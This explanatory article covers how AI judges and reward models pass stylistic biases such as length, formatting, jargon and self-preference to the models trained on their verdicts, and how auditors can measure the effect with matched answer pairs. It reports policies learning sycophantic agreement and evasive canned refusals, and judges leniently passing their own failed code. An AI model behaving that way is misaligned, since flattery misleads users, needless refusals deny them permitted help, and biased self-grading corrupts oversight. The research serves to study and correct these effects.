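# How AI judges pass their stylistic preferences to the models trained on their verdicts

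## How a model learns from an AI judge, and what counts as a stylistic bias

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Before a developer releases one as an assistant, the model goes through several rounds of training, and in the later rounds the developer often uses a second model to decide which answers are good. This second model is called the AI judge, and the model being trained is called the policy. If the judge favours some way of writing, such as long answers, bullet points, a confident tone or a particular word, the policy may adopt it, and may use it more than anyone wanted. Finding out whether this has happened to a particular model requires knowing where the judge's verdicts enter its training and having a definition of "bias" precise enough to test.

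### From raw text to verdicts

Olmo 3 is a convenient example because the Allen Institute for AI publishes the models' data and intermediate versions. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues describe the training in *Olmo 3* (2025). In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) over as many as 5.9 trillion tokens, much of it crawled text and academic papers. The pretrained model can continue a document but is a poor assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers to prompts, about 2.15 million of them for Olmo 3 Instruct, the version for everyday chat. Models wrote many of these answers. For instance, the team replaced older answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with answers from GPT-4.1. The next stage is preference training, which uses roughly 260,000 pairs of answers, each with one answer marked "chosen" and the other "rejected".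 The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. For this stage, the team used mainly tasks whose answers a program can check.

The judge is used during preference training, where it supplies only part of the signal. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 judged 125,000 of the pairs, picking the winning and losing answers from a pool of 23 open models. For another 125,000 pairs, the team used no judge and took a large model's answer as chosen and a much smaller model's answer as rejected.

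Training on AI verdicts goes back to *Constitutional AI* (2022), in which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues had a language model pick the less harmful of two answers using a written principle, and used its picks in place of human labels. More recently, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it had dropped the conventional reward model, which turns an answer into a numerical score and is usually trained on many human labels. The company says the model being trained also serves as the judge on tasks no program can check.

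### Verdicts and their routes into the policy

A verdict may be a choice between two answers, a score for one answer, or a set of marks against a rubric.

Bai and colleagues gave their judge the conversation, a principle and two answers labelled A and B, then read off the probability that it would choose each one. They used those probabilities as training labels, so a 60–40 verdict was recorded as 60–40 rather than as a win for one answer, and they got much better results that way.

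In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, grade answers from 0 to 9 and used the grades to train smaller judges. When a small judge then scored answers from the policy (the model trained on the judge's scores), they averaged the possible grades, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it. A judge that puts 70% on a 7 and 30% on an 8 gives a score of 7.3, so even a slight leaning affects the score.

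Scores and choices convert into each other. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the usual bridge between them, the probability that answer 1 beats answer 2 is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \sigma(s_1 - s_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of half a point gives about 62%. Developers typically fit a reward model by running this backwards: they look for scores that make the recorded choices likely.

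A rubric breaks the verdict into separate requirements. The judge in *Autorubric* (2026), a Gemini model from Google, marked each answer yes or no on about seven criteria that experts had selected for the prompt. The judge in *ActReview* (2026) scored each requirement from 1 to 5, and the scores were then rescaled to between 0 and 1 and combined by weight. Either way, the policy receives a single number. A rubric leaves less room for the judge's stylistic preferences, though a criterion such as "well organised" would still let the judge favour bullet points.

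As for how the verdict gets into the policy, one route is direct preference optimization (DPO). Here the judge does all its work before training starts. For each pair, DPO lowers the loss

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_c)}{\pi_0(y_c)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_r)}{\pi_0(y_r)}\right),$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen answer, $y_r$ the rejected one, $\pi$ the policy's probability for an answer and $\pi_0$ the probability before this stage. In words, the chosen answer has to gain probability relative to the rejected one. Nothing in the formula records why the judge chose it. If the chosen answers also happen to be longer, the policy can learn length along with quality, and Ettinger and colleagues say that models often do.

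A judge's labels can also be used to train a reward model, which then scores new answers from the policy. Reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Bai and colleagues used this method, with 182,831 harmlessness comparisons labelled by a model and 135,296 helpfulness comparisons labelled by people. The reward model is itself an AI judge, whoever supplied its labels, because reinforcement learning trains the policy only on the reward model's scores.

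The developer can also skip the reward model and feed a prompted judge's scores straight into reinforcement learning, with a method such as PPO or GRPO. GRPO is the easier of the two to follow. The policy writes a group of answers to one question (eight, in the runs of Liu and colleagues), the judge scores them all, and each answer receives an advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

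where $r_i$ is its score. Training pushes up answers with a positive advantage and pushes down the rest. Suppose three of the eight answers use bullet points and score 7, while five plain ones score 6. The bulleted answers get +1.29 and the plain ones −0.77. (A gap of a tenth of a point would give exactly the same advantages if nothing else separated the answers, which is one reason why small preferences can grow.)

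Pairwise choices fit this scheme less well, since comparing every pair among eight answers takes 28 comparisons. In *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the company StepFun avoids this by having a judge compare each answer with one fixed reference answer and converting the verdict into a win rate. It also builds some stylistic preferences into the reward by having the judge lower its verdict for excessive length and by giving zero to answers with overconfident claims.

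A KL penalty, a term in the objective that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point, can limit all of this. Its weight, β, plays a similar role in the DPO formula above. Recent runs use little or no KL penalty. StepFun used a weight of 0.001 in its final stage, and Liu and colleagues left the penalty out because they saw no benefit from it.

### When a preference for a style is a bias

Take the question "What are the health benefits of regular exercise?", which Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) use as an illustration in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. One answer might be:

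> Regular exercise improves heart health, strengthens bones and lifts mood.

And another:

> Regular exercise has three clear benefits that you can count on:
> - **Heart:** it improves the health of your heart.
> - **Bones:** it makes your bones stronger.
> - **Mood:** it lifts your mood.

Both answers name the same three benefits. The second takes three times as many words, sets them out as a list and sounds surer of itself. They come close to being a matched pair, that is, two answers with the same content that differ in one stylistic feature, except that three features change here at once. ("You can count on" is also a borderline case, because certainty is partly a claim about the evidence.)

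Suppose a judge picks the second answer, the bulleted one, in 80 of 100 pairs like this. The judge has a stylistic preference, which counts as a stylistic bias if it is stronger than the intended readers' own preference when the content is the same. If those readers also pick the bulleted version 80 times, the judge matches their preference and isn't biased. If they split evenly, the judge favours bullets 30 percentage points more often than they do. Bharadwaj and colleagues use much the same standard, that an ideal judge should favour the altered answer about as often as people do.

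A judge can strongly prefer a stylistic feature yet show only a fairly small bias when its choices are compared with people's. Researchers tested four reward models and three prompted language models, and found that the judges chose the more structured answer 89.5% of the time. They also had people judge 100 pairs of answers for each of five features, with three votes per pair. On structure, the reward models went against the human majority in only about 15% of cases, the lowest figure of the five.

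A preference for longer answers is a stylistic bias only if it holds when the content is the same. Outside matched pairs, longer answers usually contain more. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six AI judges scored answers from several writer models against a rubric. Within a single question, the median rank correlation between length and score was between +0.60 and +0.74 for every judge, but the longer answers tended to cover more of the rubric, and the judges were rewarding that coverage. One family of writers produced answers more than twice as long as the other's (about 520 characters against 230), yet the two families had nearly equal average scores (0.868 and 0.875). Six sets of answers is a small sample, and judges without a rubric may well behave differently, but the result shows that a correlation between length and score does not establish a bias.

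Human verdicts are no easier to interpret. In the original comparisons of *JudgmentBench* (2026), the longer text was also the one designed to be better in 99.3% of cases, so raters who judged by quality would have made nearly the same choices as raters who simply preferred longer texts. A follow-up reversed which text was longer, but rewriting the texts to a word target may also have changed their quality.

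A judge's preference for length or structure can be a merit on one kind of prompt and a bias on another, because sometimes the reader needs the extra length or structure. Numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow, but bullets can make an argument hard to follow. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that users also ask for detail explicitly. Ettinger and colleagues found extra length useful on reasoning tasks but unwelcome in ordinary conversation, and limited the length gap between chosen and rejected answers only in the conversational part of their data.

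Comparing a judge's choices with people's on ordinary pairs of answers can also give limited evidence of bias. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of human preferences between long answers, OpenAI's GPT-4o disagreed with the human choice 419 times in the test sample. In 248 of those cases (59%), it chose the longer answer where people had preferred the concise one, a tilt towards length but not an overwhelming one.

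Raters have stylistic weaknesses of their own, so one can object to using them as the standard. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's public site for comparing chatbots, concedes that its visitors may favour answers that are longer, more confident or fuller of emojis, and that it is hard to tell this apart from what they really want. The definition does not solve this problem. If the intended readers like emojis, a judge that shares their liking is not biased, even if someone else finds the result tiresome. An auditor can state, before measuring anything, who the readers are and what question they will answer. The question matters a good deal. When Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful answer over an evasive one if both were equally harmless, the harmlessness ratings of their older models were much closer together than when workers simply picked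 the more harmless answer.

### Inherited styles and where they come from

A policy has inherited a style from its judge if it would show that style less, or not at all, had the judge been indifferent to it. An indifferent judge gives both halves of a matched pair the same verdict but otherwise assesses content as before. Evidence that the judge is biased therefore does not prove that the policy inherited the bias.

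Amplification is the rise in a feature's frequency over training, and inheritance is the part of that rise caused by the judge's preference for the feature. Suppose a policy uses bullet points in 20% of its answers before training on verdicts (its starting rate) and in 55% afterwards, an amplification of 35 percentage points. If the same run with an indifferent judge would have ended at 35%, because the bulleted answers happened to be more complete and won on content, then only the other 20 points are inherited. Nobody can observe the indifferent judge directly. The nearest practical substitute is a judge swap, which repeats the run and changes only the judge.

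Olmo 3 shows how a rise in a trait after training can be wrongly attributed to the AI judge. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of sycophantic agreement, its tendency to go along with the user, more than doubled after DPO. But training only on the pairs judged by GPT-4.1 led to a lower rate than training on the pairs that involved no judge. Agreement is not purely a matter of style, but the same mistake is possible when studying length, because Ettinger and colleagues found that both kinds of pair favour longer answers.

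A policy can also inherit a style without any bias being involved, when it learns from a faithful judge to write in a way that its readers like.

A model that inherits a style gets it directly from the judge, but the judge usually got it from an earlier source, such as the human raters whose labels trained it or the text it learned from. Evasive refusals are a clear case of a style that came from raters. In Anthropic's work before Constitutional AI, crowdworkers picked the more harmless of two answers, which was often the one that declined to engage. Bai and colleagues think this probably taught the reward model to favour evasiveness, and their policies gave canned refusals on sensitive topics. The earlier source was therefore the raters, or more precisely the instructions they had received. Policies trained too long on AI labels had a different problem, stock phrases of reassurance. Formatting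 may have a similar history to evasiveness. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined a sample of 2,500 pairs from Skywork, the data that trained the four reward models they tested. When only one answer was structured, the label favoured it 65.5% of the time. They treat these labels as human choices.

Judges trained on identical preference labels can still differ because of the text they learned from earlier. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared reward models built on Google's Gemma with others built on Meta's Llama. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a Gemma-based model ranked variants of "Love" highest and a Llama-based one variants of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. The researchers found the same split in the underlying models before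 any preference training. When they trained their own reward models on each base, with matching data and settings, the difference was hard to remove. One-word answers to value-laden questions are very different from everyday prose, so these results are better evidence of a judge's preferences in wording than in layout.

An auditor needs to identify only the immediate source of a style to establish that it is inherited, but a developer who wants to remove it may need to trace it further back. A new reward model trained on the same labels may have the same stylistic preference as the old one. If the developer collects new labels but keeps the same base model, part of the preference may remain because it came from the base model.

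## Testing which styles a judge rewards

An auditor can measure a judge's stylistic bias without knowing where it came from. The work needs only a set of answers, the judge's verdicts on them, and the verdicts of some human readers. It goes roughly like this:

1. Choose the stylistic features to test, the intended readers and the question they will answer.
2. Collect prompts like those the policy will face, and build matched pairs for each feature, ideally 100 or more.
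3. Check the pairs. Count the words or bullets to confirm that the feature changed in the intended direction, and read a sample to see whether the content changed too.
4. Get the judge's verdict on every pair, in both orders.
5. Show people the same pairs, in shuffled order and with the formatting displayed as a user would see it, and take at least three votes on each.
6. For each feature, compare how often the judge and the people chose the version that has it.

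The pairs of answers used to test a judge need checking, because the model that writes them may not make the intended change. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) had a Gemini model expand 50 short answers, and 16 came out shorter than the originals. An earlier version of the analysis identified the longer answer by its position instead of its actual length, and got the length results wrong.

Both orders matter because some judges favour whichever answer comes first. Soumik found almost no such effect in five recent judges. But Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested a wider range and found that moving the worse answer to the front overturned 46% of the correct verdicts of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and 8% of those of DeepSeek-R1. If the two orders produce different verdicts, the auditor can count the pair as a tie or average the judge's probabilities.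 (Reward models score each answer separately, so the problem doesn't arise for them.)

With 100 pairs, a rate near 50% is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. An audit of this size will find large biases but miss small ones, which can grow in training.

### Why the pairs have to match

Across ordinary answers, a correlation between length and score also reflects whatever else comes with length. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *RATE*, using as the judge a small model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative and whose scores should hardly depend on length. They selected sets of reviews in which the long ones were increasingly likely to be positive. The apparent effect of length changed sharply from set to set, although the classifier stayed the same.

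Comparing each answer with a rewritten version of itself avoids this. A language model can do the rewriting, but it also makes changes it wasn't asked to make. GPT-4o, for example, nearly always corrects typos. To test how much this matters, the researchers added typos to film reviews, but only to those that began with a vowel. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the reviews that began with a vowel to begin with a consonant, and vice versa. A reward model's score shouldn't depend on a review's first letter. Yet one review with typos scored −7.6, and its rewrite, which began with a consonant and had no typos, scored −5.6. Comparing only these scores would make it seem that beginning with a vowel lowered the score by two points.

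RATE deals with this by rewriting the answer a second time, to put the feature back. The restored review began with a vowel again but was still free of typos, and it scored −5.6, exactly the same as the first rewrite. Comparing the two rewrites therefore gives an effect of zero, which is right. In symbols, for an answer $y$ that has the feature, the estimated effect is

$$\delta = R\big(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - R\big(\mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big),$$

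where $R$ is the judge's score, $\mathrm{Re}(y,0)$ is a rewrite of $y$ without the feature and $\mathrm{Re}(y,1)$ a rewrite with it. For an answer that lacks the feature, it is

$$\delta = R\big(\mathrm{Re}(y,1)\big) - R\big(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,1),0)\big).$$

The auditor averages $\delta$ over all the answers. The comparison leaves out the original text, so any changes the rewriter makes to every text cancel out. As the researchers added more typos, the estimates from single rewrites and from plain averages moved further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

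A second rewrite cancels the rewriter's unwanted changes if the rewriter makes the same ones when adding the feature as when removing it, and if those changes affect the score equally whether or not the feature is present. I expect length to break the first condition, since a model may add facts when it lengthens an answer and drop them when it shortens one. A second rewrite doesn't cancel those changes, so someone still has to read the pairs.

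Adding a feature and removing it can also change a judge's verdicts by different amounts. An auditor who fears that a policy will pick up bullet points mostly needs to know how adding bullets to plain answers changes the verdicts.

Reber and colleagues applied RATE to several leading reward models and found that length had a much smaller effect than plain averages had suggested. They think much of what people call length bias may be an artefact of comparing averages. But they collected no human verdicts, so their results show how the reward models score responses, not whether readers would agree.

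### Computing skew and miscalibration

Bharadwaj and colleagues built their pairs with RATE and added the human side. They summarise each feature with two rates. Let $\Delta s_i$ be the judge's score for the version of pair $i$ that has more of the feature, minus its score for the other version. Let $h_i$ be 1 if most people chose the version with more of the feature, and 0 otherwise. Over $N$ pairs,

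$$\text{Skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\Delta s_i > 0], \qquad \text{Miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|\,\mathbb{1}[\Delta s_i > 0] - h_i\,\big|,$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Skew is how often the judge picks the version with the feature, and miscalibration is how often it disagrees with the human majority.

Here are ten invented pairs, each with a bulleted and a plain version of the same answer:

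| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score gap, bulleted minus plain | +0.8 | +0.3 | +1.1 | −0.2 | +0.5 | +0.1 | +0.9 | +0.4 | −0.6 | +0.7 |
| Judge's choice | bullets | bullets | bullets | plain | bullets | bullets | bullets | bullets | plain | bullets |
| People's choice | bullets | plain | bullets | bullets | plain | plain | bullets | bullets | plain | plain |

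The judge chose bullets in eight of the ten pairs, a skew of 80%, while people chose them in five, a skew of 50%. The judge's stylistic bias is the difference, 30 percentage points. The judge and people disagree on five pairs (2, 4, 5, 6 and 10), so miscalibration is 50%.

Miscalibration is higher than the bias because it counts disagreements in both directions. In four of the ten pairs only the judge chose bullets, and in one pair only the people did. The bias is the difference, three in ten, and the miscalibration is the sum, five in ten. A judge can therefore be badly miscalibrated without any stylistic bias. If the judge and the people each chose bullets half the time, but never in the same pair, the bias would be zero and the miscalibration would be 100%.

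Zero miscalibration is also an unrealistic target, because people disagree. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate for each feature, counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. The rate was 71.9% for length, so the average rater voted against the majority about 28% of the time. For structure, it was 80.7%, so the average rater voted against the majority about 19% of the time, compared with about 15% for the reward models.

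### Five features and seven judges

The five features in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* were length, structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. The queries for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. The sycophancy queries were generated so that each expressed an opinion, for example that modern art is lazy. The vagueness queries were questions about language-processing research, 78 written by people and 22 generated. GPT-4o wrote all the answers and rewrites.

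The four reward models, based on Gemma and Llama, had between 2 and 27 billion parameters. The three prompted judges were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Paid online participants supplied the human votes, except on vagueness, where three of the researchers voted because the questions needed expertise.

Across the five features, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The average hides a lot:

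- Structure: people chose the structured answer about as often as the reward models did, so there was hardly any bias.
- Length: the reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time and people 33.7%, a bias of about 26 points.
- Jargon: the reward models chose the technical version 47.5% of the time. That looks neutral until one learns that people chose it only 20.9% of the time. Miscalibration exceeded 50%. A judge that picked jargon at random 47.5% of the time would have scored about 49%, so the reward models' choices were no closer to people's than chance.
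- Vagueness: the reward models chose the vaguer version about 61% of the time, and miscalibration again exceeded 50%.
- Sycophancy: the reward models chose the flattering version slightly less often than people did. The prompted judges chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time, against about 50% for people.

The vagueness result is the least clearly about style. The rewriting prompt asked for an answer that touches on many things "without providing enough detail", which changes the answer's content. I would treat this result as a test of whether judges notice missing substance. Anyone reusing the prompts will also find that the printed instruction for undoing structure is identical to the one for undoing flattery. This is probably a copying error, but if the researchers used that instruction, the structure pairs are suspect.

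To see whether the preferences came from the training data, the researchers measured each feature in both answers (counting tokens for length, for example) and correlated the difference with which answer won. On the matched pairs, reward models tended to choose the answer with more of a feature (an average correlation of +0.36), while people slightly tended to choose the one with less (−0.12).

In the sample of Skywork training pairs, the labels favoured jargon much less than structure. When only one answer contained jargon, that answer won 54.4% of the time. In ordinary answers, jargon may come with expertise, and a reward model can't learn from the labels alone which of the two won the vote. This explanation fits length less well. The correlation between length and human choice was about the same in the training data as on the matched pairs, where people tended to choose the shorter version.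 Some of the reward models' preference for length may therefore come from something other than a simple imbalance in the labels, perhaps the base models.

### Repairing the reward models

The same rewriting can produce training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues took Skywork pairs in which neither answer showed the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They left the chosen answer unchanged, so only the rejected answer had the feature. They made between 500 and 1,000 such pairs per feature, added some ordinary Chatbot Arena examples for the structure and jargon features, and trained the reward models further on this data.

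Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely moved. By feature, the changes in percentage points were as follows, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
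| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to +11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to +0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to +14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to +6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to +18.7) |

Miscalibration fell by clearly more than noise only for vagueness and jargon. It may have risen for structure and sycophancy, which would make sense because the reward models had not been rewarding these features more than people did, and the new data trained them to reward these features less. The repair lowers the reward for a feature whether or not there was a bias to correct, so an audit has to establish that the bias exists before the repair is applied.

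Training on length, jargon and vagueness together also worked. The reward models' skew towards length fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, still above the human figure of 33.7%, and their skew towards jargon fell to just over 23%, close to the human figure of 20.9%. The researchers did not train a policy on the repaired reward models.

### Judges differ, sometimes in direction

Auditing one judge reveals little about another. Soumik gave five prompted judges 50 pairs of answers, each with a short answer and a padded one that averaged 2.8 times the length and was meant to add no facts. Another 50 pairs each had one answer with markdown formatting (headers, bullets, bold) and one in plain prose. Each score below is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer or the formatted version, minus the share in which it chose the other, so 0 means no preference.

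| Judge | Longer, simple prompt | Longer, step-by-step prompt | Markdown, simple prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.68 |

With the simple prompt, Claude favoured the shorter answers, while Llama and both Gemini models favoured the padded ones. Claude's preference could easily be chance, because its score of −0.12 is a net difference of six pairs out of 50. The score also turned positive when the prompt asked the judge to reason step by step, and GPT-4o's score moved even further, from −0.04 to +0.26. The auditor therefore has to test the judge with the exact prompt that training will use.

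A judge that likes padding may still recognise substance. Soumik also cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length, and all five judges preferred the complete version, in 88% to 100% of cases.

The markdown scores depend heavily on the topic. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude chose markdown every time for mathematics questions, but their scores for creative writing fell to +0.25 and 0.00 respectively. To check whether the preference for markdown is a bias, two people (one of them Soumik) judged 30 of the pairs and chose markdown 57% of the time. On the same pairs, GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time and the other four judges 73% to 97%. The two people agreed with each other only 53% of the time, so the human figure is uncertain, but it would have to be very wrong to match the judges near 97%.

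Zhou and colleagues ran a harsher test, in which style works against quality. They started from pairs with human preference labels. A Gemini model then removed a feature from the better answer and added it to the worse one, and a stronger Gemini model weeded out pairs where the worse answer no longer looked worse. The result for each judge is the share of its originally correct verdicts that became wrong. (Since a model did the weeding, pairs that fooled that model are missing, and the rates may be too low.)

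For length, the rates ranged from 11% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 74% for Auto-J-13B, a model fine-tuned specifically for judging. For attractive formatting, they ranged from 12% to 62%. General accuracy was a poor guide for developers who want a reward model that resists such cues. Two reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B were right on 83.1% and 83.0% of the unaltered pairs, yet style and identity cues overturned 23.3% of one model's correct verdicts and 11.4% of the other's.

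### Preference for text like the judge's own

Besides favouring particular features that an auditor can name, a judge may favour its own overall style of writing. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) looked for this bias in Chatbot Arena conversations, where users had voted between two models' answers. As the judge, GPT-4 agreed with users 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. The researchers measure the bias as the difference between these rates, 0.52.

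That figure is probably too high. Users preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 pairs, so it was usually the better one. If some of the 278 votes against it were careless, a fair judge would also have disagreed with them and looked biased. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) raises the same problem with early tests in general. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) avoided the problem by using tasks with known answers, such as mathematics problems, and found that strong models favour their own answers mostly because those answers are right. But when their own answers were wrong, stronger models favoured them more often than weaker models did.

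*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that a real bias remains. Judges predicted whether computer programs would pass particular tests, and a machine could then check the predictions. When a program had failed a test, GPT-5 as the judge wrongly passed it 38% of the time if GPT-5 had written it, and about 2% of the time if another developer's model had. Strong models make subtler mistakes, which explains only part of the gap. On tests that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed, GPT-5 was still about five times as likely to pass its own program as Claude's.

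I doubt this result is about style, because a model that misread the problem while writing the program may well misread it again while judging. The bias is also not universal. On medical conversations, where a vote among five models served as the reference, GPT-5 was lenient with its own answers, but Llama 4 Maverick was stricter with its own than with other models'.

Wataoka and colleagues offer an explanation that does concern style, namely that judges like text that is familiar to them. The usual measure is perplexity,

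$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\Big),$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the model gives to the $t$-th of the text's $T$ tokens. A text close to what the model would have written itself has a low perplexity. Among six open models, five clearly favoured answers with lower perplexity, and four of those did so more strongly than people did. For most of them, it made little difference whether one of the answers was the judge's own. On this account, a judge favours its own text simply because no other text is as familiar. The researchers couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4, the model with the largest bias, but they found the same tendency in several Llama models.

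Familiarity probably doesn't fully explain judges' preferences. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), which had judges compare answers in different languages, found a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity and preference, and a language bias that remained when perplexity was equal. Pombal and colleagues looked at the quarter of answers most familiar to each judge. If familiarity explained everything, judges should treat their own answers in this group like anyone else's. On the programming tests, they were still 1.48 times as likely to pass their own failed answers as other models' failed answers. The ratio was a negligible 1.03 on the medical conversations and 0.94 on a test of following instructions, which indicates no self-preference on that test.

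The programming results split more clearly by whether the judge recognised its own work. The ratio was 1.88 for programs that the judge identified as its own and 0.72 for those it didn't.

If an auditor has GPT-4o rewrite one half of a pair and then judge it against someone else's original, the model may favor the rewrite because it is its own prose. Rewriting twice helps here too, because both halves then come from the same model. Using a rewriter from a different model family than the judge is a sensible extra precaution.

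### Answers the policy has not learned to write

All of these tests use answers written before training on the judge's verdicts begins, and the policy will go on to write different ones. Soumik's padded answers averaged 178 words, so the verdicts on them don't show how the same judges would treat 1,000-word answers. A judge that is indifferent to one emoji may not be indifferent to twenty. The policy can also combine features that the audit varied one at a time, or find a feature that nobody tested.

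Reber and colleagues acknowledge that the size of a reward model's response to a feature isn't enough to predict how a policy trained on that model will behave. A bias of 26 points towards length could lead to slightly longer answers or to much longer ones.

An auditor can make the test cover more of the answers the policy may later produce by exaggerating the stylistic features well beyond their present level, and by repeating the audit during training with answers from the partly trained policy. No finite set of pairs will cover all possible answers, so a pass applies only to answers like the ones in the test.

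## How training amplifies a small preference, with formatting as the test case

How far a policy drifts towards a style depends on how many extra points the judge gives for it, how often the policy already writes that way, and how hard training pushes towards high scores. A standard formula combines these three factors. Real training runs don't meet its assumptions exactly, but it shows how a judge that prefers bold text only 60% of the time could produce a policy that uses bold in nearly every answer. Formatting suits experiments because removing the bold from an answer changes none of its words, so the two versions form an almost perfect matched pair.

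### What a fixed bonus does to the odds

Training with a KL penalty looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $r(y)$ is the judge's score for answer $y$ and $\pi_0$ is again the policy before training. The solution has a known form, which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, also take as their starting point:

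$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Each answer's new probability is its starting probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divided by a constant $Z$, which makes the probabilities of all answers to the prompt add up to 1.

Suppose the score consists of a part for content and a fixed bonus $b$ for bold text. Add up the new probabilities of all the bolded answers to a prompt, do the same for the plain ones, and divide the first total by the second. $Z$ cancels. If the content scores have the same distribution among bolded answers as among plain ones, they cancel too. With $p_0$ as the starting rate of bold and $p^*$ as the rate at the optimum, this leaves

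$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\; e^{b/\beta}.$$

The bonus therefore multiplies the odds of bold (the number of bolded answers for each plain one) by $e^{b/\beta}$.

Take a judge that gives the bolded version of every matched pair a 60% chance of winning. Under the Bradley–Terry model, its bonus is $b = \ln(0.6/0.4) = \ln 1.5$, or about 0.41 points. A policy that starts with bold in 10% of its answers has odds of 1 to 9. At β = 0.5, the multiplier is $1.5^2 = 2.25$, which makes the odds 1 to 4 and the rate 20%. At β = 0.1, the multiplier is $1.5^{10}$, about 58, and the rate is about 86%. The same preference gives very different results from other starting rates:

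| Starting rate | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 37% | 97% |
| 10% | 14% | 20% | 86% | 99.7% |
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 98% | 99.97% |

In principle, DPO amplifies the preference by the same amount. If the bolded version wins 60% of the matched pairs, the DPO loss is lowest when β times the difference between the two log-ratios equals ln 1.5, which again multiplies the odds by $1.5^{1/\beta}$.

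The change in odds depends only on the ratio of $b$ to β. As Lamparth and colleagues note, multiplying every score by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by it, so two reward models that rank every pair of answers identically can still train different policies. An auditor therefore can't predict the change from a win rate on matched pairs alone. A reward model that adds 0.01 points for bold, and otherwise scores both versions alike, will choose the bolded version every time, but training with it at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of bold by only about 1.1. The auditor also needs the average score gap between the two versions, in the units that training uses.

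### What the formula leaves out

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a more general version for any feature that an answer either has or lacks. (They write β for the strength of the push, the inverse of its meaning here.) For one prompt,

$$p^* - p_0 = \frac{p_0(1-p_0)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z},$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the starting policy's answers that have the feature, and $m_0$ is the average over those that lack it. Their subject is agreement with a user's false beliefs, but the algebra applies equally to bullet points.

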